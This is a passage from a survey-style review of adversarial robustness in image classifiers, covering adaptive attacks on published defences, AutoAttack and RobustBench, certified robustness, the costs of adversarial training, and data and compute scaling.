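Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the designers' own tests, a black-box attack cut accuracy to 67% while their white-box attack left it at 80%, which was a warning sign. PixelDefend uses a generative model to redraw the image before classifying it. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which also redraws the image and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

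In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018, and to nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one, although the designers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Most of the defences offered no more protection than an undefended or baseline model.

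Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. Designers had often tested their defences with attacks that had beaten earlier ones, without considering what would beat their own. One defence ended by taking an exponential and then a logarithm. These steps cancel out mathematically, but their rounding errors made the gradient unstable. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by removing both steps.

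Another defence tried to detect adversarial images. Its designers had noticed that standard attacks produce images on which the network is either unusually confident or unusually likely to change its prediction when noise is added. They reported that checking for these signs caught 71.4% of adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images whose label scores resembled those of ordinary photographs and stayed stable under noise. All of these images fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them because it had learned to recognise features of particular attacks, which an attacker can change.

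Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen cannot be used to estimate how often defences fail. It does show that expert reviewers and a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack were not enough to catch these failures. Combining defences does not reliably solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that several weak defences together were not much harder to beat than the individual ones.

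### Why adversarial training survived

The two defences that held up in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training. One was the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% under the attacks that Athalye and colleagues ran, slightly above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured. The other trained on adversarial examples made in advance for a separate network. Its designers had claimed only 16% accuracy against perturbations limited to about half the usual size, and re-testing gave 15%.

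PGD training does not depend on hiding the gradient, because the attack used in training also needs the gradient. If the gradient became useless, that attack would fail, and a stronger one would later fool the network, as happened with networks trained on FGSM. Mądry and colleagues had also already run every check that later appeared on the list of warning signs.

Adding another defence sometimes made adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 30%, well below adversarial training alone, because its designers had trained against a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several of the combined defences they tested.

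The measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks still fell as attacks improved, but only by a few points. AutoAttack lowered it from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 56.43% to 53.08% for the TRADES network. In the same set of tests, the measured accuracy of one rival defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. The estimate for the network of Mądry and colleagues has probably settled, since researchers have attacked it for years and the best two attacks on the RobustBench leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points.

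### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An adaptive attack takes expertise and time, and two testers may get different results. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without adjusting settings. AutoAttack's designers combined four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, using the ordinary loss;
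- the same attack with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most plausible wrong labels;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

The replacement loss deals with a common cause of masking. If a network multiplies all its label scores by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but the probability of the top label rounds to 1 and the slopes of the ordinary loss round to zero. The replacement loss takes the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a ratio of 0.5, and so do scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000.

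An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. This is stricter than reporting accuracy under the best single attack. If one attack fools a network on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on images 31 to 70, each leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they leave 30%. Using different attacks also helps when one of them fails completely. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD with the ordinary loss left an accuracy of 89.48%, while the version with the replacement loss left 0%.

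Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 networks without random components had lower accuracy than their original papers reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on this test. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Each ranking has a fixed budget, such as 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for CIFAR-10 or 4/255 for ImageNet. Entrants need a public paper and must share their trained network so that the organisers can run AutoAttack on it themselves. If someone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy.

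RobustBench excludes classifiers that generally have zero gradients, give randomised answers, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs usually make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably. They acknowledge that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard by keeping good defences off it.

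The test can overestimate the robustness of even a permitted network. One entry used k-winners-take-all, a design that switches off all but the strongest units in each layer, which makes the network's output jump when the image changes slightly. Its designers reported an accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. The black-box Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks, which is a warning sign, so Croce and colleagues ran it 30 times instead of once and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack specifically for this defence, and it lowered the accuracy of a similar network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

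AutoAttack now warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish. More generally, designers know the test in advance and can adjust a defence until it passes, either on purpose or simply by keeping whatever scores well. The published accuracy will then overstate the defence's robustness, so Croce and colleagues ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. They also say that a high rank does not guarantee safety in use, because real attackers need not keep to the leaderboard's perturbation limits.

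### Language models as testers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy beat all thirteen defences. Two of those researchers later helped to test that claim in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which gave language-model agents the code of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. An agent succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images.

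The researchers found 211 suitable defence papers with public code, but could get the code running for only 46. Most of the failures were due to outdated software and missing instructions. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

In the conference version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 did about as well as the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises (79% and 75%) but broke more than twice as many of the real implementations (30% and 13%). Much of the difficulty came from the software. In the earlier version of the study, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents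 kept calling functions that the release did not have.

When an agent breaks a defence in this benchmark, the result is not conclusive, because the researchers sometimes used simplified versions or settings that may not have been the best. An agent's failure to break a defence is even weaker evidence about it, and agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so the success rates would probably be higher today. Testing cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the earlier version, so a designer could run such an agent before publishing, as a supplement to AutoAttack.

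The same approach is spreading to defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to fully or largely break 12 of these defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that such automated research should become the minimum test for a defence.

### Certified robustness

An attack gives an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, and certificates can give a lower limit. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's classification of a particular image. The lower limit is called certified accuracy, and it is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

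The lower limit from proofs and the upper limit from attacks are sometimes close. For one MNIST network, trained with certification in mind, the proofs cover 93.32% of the test digits at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left an accuracy of 93.96%, below the 96.38% its designers had earlier reported under attack. The accuracy under the strongest possible attack must be between 93.32% and 93.96%, so no future attack within that budget can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points.

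Croce and colleagues note that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially if the model was not trained to be certified, so RobustBench reports only upper limits on robustness. When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, its designers judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on data like CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed.

Exact proofs about a network's layers become impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the network's answers. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a way to certify robustness in the ℓ2 norm. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the top label has a probability of at least p_A under this noise, and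 every other label has at most p_B, then the answer stays the same for every perturbation δ with

‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Perturbing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If this shift is small enough compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the top label must remain the most probable. Because the program estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, and each classification requires many runs of the network.

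With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guarantee covers changes up to an ℓ2 length of 0.32, while the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 allows lengths up to 1.74. If every value in the image shifts by the same amount, the guarantee covers a shift of only about 1.5/255.

To reach 1.74 with the same noise, the network would have to give other labels fewer than two votes in a trillion, which no practical sample could confirm. With σ = 1, about 96% of the votes for the winning label would be enough, but the noise would have a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white, making a small photograph very hard to recognise. Smoothing is therefore much better suited to small ℓ2 budgets than to the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where the leaderboard scores for adversarial training remain upper limits on robust accuracy.

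## What does adversarial training cost?

Adversarial training has held up better under testing than other defences, but it multiplies the computation for each update and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also makes networks overfit, meaning they do much better on their training images than on new ones.

### Computing time

A forward pass runs an image through the network's layers to get an answer, and a backward pass runs back through them to compute the slopes of the loss. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes slopes for both the weights and the values passed between layers. An ordinary update therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

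An attack step doesn't compute gradients for the weights, so it takes about as much compute as two forward passes. With k attack steps, an update takes about 2k + 3 forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary update. That is 5.7 times as much compute for seven steps and 7.7 times for ten. TRADES takes more because it also compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 27 forward passes for a TRADES update with ten steps: 20 for the steps, one for the clean output that the attack is meant to move away from, and six for the final loss and the weight update. That is about nine times the compute of an ordinary update.

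Measured times roughly agree with these counts. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported that ordinary training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes, while seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes, 6.9 times as long. On ImageNet, adversarial training needed more computing power than most laboratories had. One earlier group had used 53 graphics processors and another had used 128.

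Shafahi and colleagues proposed a variant called "free" adversarial training that needs less computation. A single backward pass can give slopes for both the weights and the pixels, so their program uses each pass to update both the network and the perturbation. It trains on each batch m times in a row to give the attack several steps, and makes proportionally fewer passes over the data to keep the total number of updates the same. The last perturbation for one batch becomes the starting point for the next.

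With each batch repeated eight times (m = 8), training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The network scored 86.0% on clean images and 46.8% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for seven-step PGD training. Clean accuracy fell as batches were repeated more times, from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10. On ImageNet, the method took two days on four processors to train a network with about 40% accuracy under PGD.

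### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that "free" training worked mainly because its attack did not start at the original image. They went back to FGSM, which had failed completely against PGD in the tests by Mądry and colleagues, and simply started it from a random point within the budget. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

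| Starting point of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

An update with this method takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, whereas the original PGD code took about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of that difference came from changes unrelated to the attack. They used a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cut the number of passes over the data from 205 to 15. With the same changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes.

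Wong and colleagues described one-step training as equally effective, but in their own results PGD did better when training ran longer. Seven-step PGD with the faster techniques reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the best one-step run in the table reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255, one-step training matched the robust accuracy of "free" training (about 43%) in 12 hours instead of 52, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

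The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Over a few passes through the data, a reasonably robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD, even on its training images. Its accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rises rapidly at the same time, as *SORA* describes, so anyone who monitors only that attack will think the network is improving.

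Both failed runs trained on too narrow a set of perturbations. A full FGSM step from the original image moves nearly every value by exactly ε. A step of 2ε from a random point always overshoots the budget, and projection brings the value back to the edge. In both cases the network hardly ever trains on smaller changes, and Wong and colleagues argue that it becomes robust only to changes at the edge. When they ran PGD on a network that had failed this way, a larger share of the changes lay between zero and ε than when they ran it on a network that had trained successfully.

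This failure is easy to detect. After each pass through the data, the program runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stops training if accuracy suddenly drops. Restoring the weights from before the collapse gave 38.9% robust accuracy in the first failed run and 40.4% in the other, but clean accuracy was only about 71% because training had ended so early. Preventing the collapse is better, and *SORA* groups the methods for doing so into those that add more random noise, those that adjust the step size during training, and others, such as starting the attack from perturbations saved earlier in training.

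Researchers have not settled on a cause of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) relates it to backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger planted in its training data. On that account, the FGSM pattern acts as the trigger, which fits the label leaking seen in networks trained on FGSM. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that when the collapse happens, a network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. Losing these features could be a cause of the lost robustness or another symptom of the collapse.

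### Accuracy on ordinary images

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but they rarely say how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* supplies that comparison for 186 models from four RobustBench rankings. It sets each model's clean accuracy against several references, including the best published ordinary model and an ordinary model with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and size of layers. The average gaps, in percentage points, are:

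| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The last column is the better measure of the effect of adversarial training itself, since the best ordinary models also differ in design and often in training data. It is approximate because 94 models had no ordinary result for their exact architecture and are compared with a related architecture instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, based on ten models, and the CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly.

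The accuracy gap has narrowed since 2020. Robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking averaged 14.9 points below the best ordinary model in 2020 and 8.1 points below in 2024. On ImageNet, the gap fell from 30.0 to 13.7 points. The best ordinary accuracy hardly changed over this period, so the gap narrowed because the robust models improved, some of which used larger networks and extra data. Progress on CIFAR-100 has been slower, and even its ten most robust models average 21 points below the best ordinary one. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so these figures may miss later improvements.

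The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ budgets. Its clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% at 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. At the largest budget, using clean images for half of each batch raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. On MNIST, a budget of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy. With very few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, probably because the altered images made up for some of the missing data.

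Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Shafahi and colleagues found that PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 45.8%. If all errors are equally harmful, that makes the training worthwhile only when attackers alter more than about one image in seven. Few systems face attacks that often, but an error chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one.

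### A case where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple classification task in which no training method can remove this loss of accuracy, even with unlimited data.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

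An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The features then centre on −0.03y instead of 0.03y, exactly as if they came from the other class, and averaging them gives the right label only 0.1% of the time. Reversing the reliable feature would take a change of more than 1.

A better classifier cannot avoid this. An input is "conflicting" if its reliable feature indicates one label but its weak features come from the other class, and "agreeing" if both indicate the same label. Let q be the share of conflicting inputs on which the classifier follows the reliable feature, and r the share of agreeing inputs on which it chooses the label that neither indicates.

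On clean data, the weak features always come from the correct class, and the reliable feature is wrong with probability 1 − p. Under the attack, the weak features always come from the wrong class. So:

- clean error = (1 − p)q + pr
- accuracy under attack = pq + (1 − p)r

The term pq is p/(1 − p) times the matching term in the clean error. The term (1 − p)r is at most p/(1 − p) times its counterpart, pr, because p is at least one half. Adding the two gives

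accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches the limit, with 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

The problem persists with more training examples because the correct answer for a conflicting input depends on whether someone attacked it. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and scores 95% on both measures.

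They saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. A later section discusses whether deep networks depend on such "non-robust features" in photographs.

### Are real images like this?

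Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the classes in real image collections are too far apart for this argument to apply. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They found similar separation in MNIST, and in SVHN and a subset of ImageNet after removing a few duplicate or very noisy images.

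Separation of this kind guarantees that a perfect classifier exists. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. An image shifted by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly. In the toy task, the random noise has no upper limit, so the classes overlap and the guarantee fails. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

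The measurement supports less than that. A finite sample from the toy task would also pass their test, because any two examples with 10,000 noisy features will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of them, while the budget is only 0.06. Points in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always far apart, whether or not a trade-off exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the available images and not the full distribution. Building their perfect classifier would also require every possible image of each class, which no training set can provide.

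Their experiments are better evidence that current methods are at fault. After PGD training on CIFAR-10, a network classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly and about 93% of the attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network had thus learned a function that was accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but much of that accuracy and robustness did not carry over to new images. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images was only 6.2 points.

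Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the gap. With TRADES at β = 6, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With plain PGD training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. At least part of the loss of accuracy is therefore avoidable, though dropout did not remove most of it.

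Human vision may not prove that accuracy and robustness can go together. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, a network limited to the patterns people use would also lose some accuracy, and its training would not be at fault.

Recent work has tried to improve both clean and robust accuracy. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) examined the images that an adversarially trained network still misclassifies under attack. They found that the attack changed the network's outputs less on these images than on the ones it classified correctly, although most researchers had assumed that the network had not learned the failures well enough. They infer that training pushes too hard to keep outputs constant, so they added a term that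 makes the output change steadily along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. They report gains in both kinds of accuracy. Their explanation is less certain than the gains, because an image near the decision boundary can be misclassified after only a small change in output, however well the network has learned it.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) likewise aims to raise clean and robust accuracy together instead of choosing a better balance between them. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one model on clean images and on a range of perturbation budgets. With clean images weighted the same as each budget, a wide network scored 94.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.3% at 8/255. Doubling the weight on clean images raised clean accuracy to 94.6% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 46.6%. Both versions scored higher on both measures than the 2017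 network of Mądry and colleagues. If results like this hold up under adaptive attacks, much of the accuracy lost in 2017 came from the training method.

### Robust overfitting

The large gap in robust accuracy between training and test images grows during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as PGD training continues, even though the network keeps improving on its training images.

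Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this robust overfitting is gradual and affects networks trained on strong, many-step attacks. The five-step check on training images would not reveal it, because accuracy on those images keeps rising. To detect it, a trainer has to set aside some images, attack them regularly during training, and watch for a drop in accuracy.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point where robust accuracy on the held-out images was highest. According to Yang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues tried several standard ways to reduce overfitting, and only early stopping helped, to a certain degree. Those trials did not include dropout. Early stopping also matters when researchers compare methods, since a new loss can appear better than an old one just because its training ended closer to the peak.

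Weight averaging is another remedy. The final network uses the average of the weights from many points late in training, which smooths out the effect of the last few updates. Wang and Liu describe a version that combines this with knowledge distillation, in which the network learns from another network's probabilities instead of from labels that treat one class as certain. Both techniques discourage the network from fitting individual training images too closely.

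## How far can more data and computing power take it?

Early stopping and weight averaging make better use of a fixed set of training images, but enlarging the set has helped more. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% in 2017, for the network of Mądry and colleagues, to 71% in 2023. Much of the rise came from extra training images, and image-generating networks eventually supplied most of these.

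### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a classifier can need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. In a simple version of their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature is either y or −y, with random noise from a bell curve added. The learner must learn from examples which features are reversed.

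Suppose there are 10,000 features and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A single feature then indicates the right label only 58% of the time. But a classifier can get its weights from just one labelled example, by multiplying the example by its label. On new inputs, its margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can lower the margin by 0.5 times the total size of the weights. Perfect weights would all have size 1, so the attacker could lower the margin by only 5,000. Weights learned from one example consist mostly of that example's noise and have an average size of about 4.1, so the attacker can lower the margin by about 20,300, and robust accuracy is close to zero.

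Averaging several examples cancels some of the noise in the weights. With five examples, an attacker can lower the classifier's score by about 9,800, and robust accuracy is a little over 50%. With ten, the attacker can lower it by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy exceeds 99%. The noise in the weights barely affects clean accuracy because it is unrelated to the noise in a new input, but an attacker can exploit all of it at once.

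The gap between the data needed for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy widens as the number of features, d, grows. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the fourth root of d. One example is still enough for high clean accuracy, but the number of examples needed for robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget grows roughly in proportion to √d. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, so a better training method would not remove the need for more data.

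The theorems include an exception for features that take only two values, as MNIST pixels nearly do. A classifier that first applies a threshold to each such feature needs no extra examples for robustness. This is consistent with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which learned thresholds through adversarial training. The theorems don't establish how many photographs CIFAR-10 would require, but a shortage of data would explain why robust networks do so much better on their training images than on new ones.

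### Unlabelled and generated images

Most of the extra training examples don't need human labels. Carmon and colleagues showed this for a simple theoretical model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and then tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images, used it to label 500,000 photographs from the internet, and trained a robust network on both sets. Robust accuracy reached 59.5%, even though some of the classifier's labels were wrong.

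RobustBench lists these results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each network:

| Year | Layers in the network | Images added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 28 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 70 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | 70 | photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
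| 2021 | 70 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 70 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2023 | 70, modified design | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 71.1% |

The two 2020 results are the most directly comparable, because Gowal and colleagues used the same network design in both. Extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and clean accuracy by almost six. A lack of data therefore explains part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

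Extra images can also make up for a smaller network. An 18-layer network from 2021, trained with 100 million generated images, has a robust accuracy of 58.5%, slightly above that of the 70-layer network trained without extra images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured only 44.3% for an 18-layer network with plain adversarial training and no extra images.

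The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. It is surprising that these images help, because the diffusion models learned from the same 50,000 photographs. Any information the images add about horses or ships beyond what is in those photographs can only come from assumptions built into the models' design.

A likely explanation is that a nearly endless supply of new pictures prevents memorisation. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network with different shares of generated images. Training lasted as long as 1,000 passes through the original set:

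| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Leaving out all the real photographs made almost no difference. The network was a vision transformer, which overfits small datasets easily, so the gain may be larger than it would be for other designs. The quality of the generated images also matters. The 2023 result in the earlier table used half as many generated images as the 2021 result, from a better diffusion model, and was more than four points higher.

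### A scaling law with a term for image quality

In 2023 it was still unclear whether CIFAR-10 was unsolved only because nobody had trained a large enough network on enough images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

They trained eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on sets of between 5 million and 100 million generated images, and a network normally saw each image only once. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a score of 0 means the statistics match. The settings' scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

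With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, their main formula, with its fitted constants, is:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

A larger network shrinks the term containing N, and more images shrink the term containing D. Neither affects the last term, which is the minimum loss. Poor-quality images raise that minimum and reduce the benefit of adding more of them. The loss here is the TRADES loss, so it reflects performance on both clean and adversarial images.

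Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy with a fitted straight line: robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. For their largest network, with 100 million images from the best generator, the predicted loss is about 0.73, which converts to a robust accuracy of about 71%. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and are about one percentage point higher than those for AutoAttack.

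The formula also predicted losses for two generator settings left out of the fit. It fitted the worst generator badly, so the researchers made a second formula that covers all seven.

The advice was to increase network size and the number of training images at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the previous record. A model trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

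The largest run used 300 million different generated images, mixed with real ones at a ratio of seven to one. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71%, three points above the previous record.

Halving the distance to the floor takes several hundred times as much computation, even when network size and data grow together in the best proportion. Training already takes about 7,800 arithmetic operations per weight for each image, compared with about six per weight for each word fragment in ordinary language-model training. Part of the difference comes from the ten attack steps, and part from convolutional networks applying each weight at many places in the picture.

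Under the formula from Bartoldson and colleagues, training on unlimited images of perfect quality would bring the loss close to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With unlimited images from their best generator, the ceiling would be about 84%. They estimated that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations even with perfect data, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 processors of the kind used to train large AI models in 2024.

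The estimate of the computing power needed is more reliable than the exact ceiling. The record run used a little over 10^21 operations, and the prediction extends to almost a billion times that. The second formula has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling nearer 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks and one training method, and a different design could have a lower floor. Still, they make it very unlikely that scaling up the 2024 recipe would be enough to solve CIFAR-10.

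### Images that no longer show what the label says

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some of the attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. The standard test assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack.

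Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes. The human raters classified the unaltered versions afterwards, so the originals could not give the answers away. On average, people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, and every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the attacked images correctly.

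An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a visible object of the wrong class, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images no longer showed a clear object.

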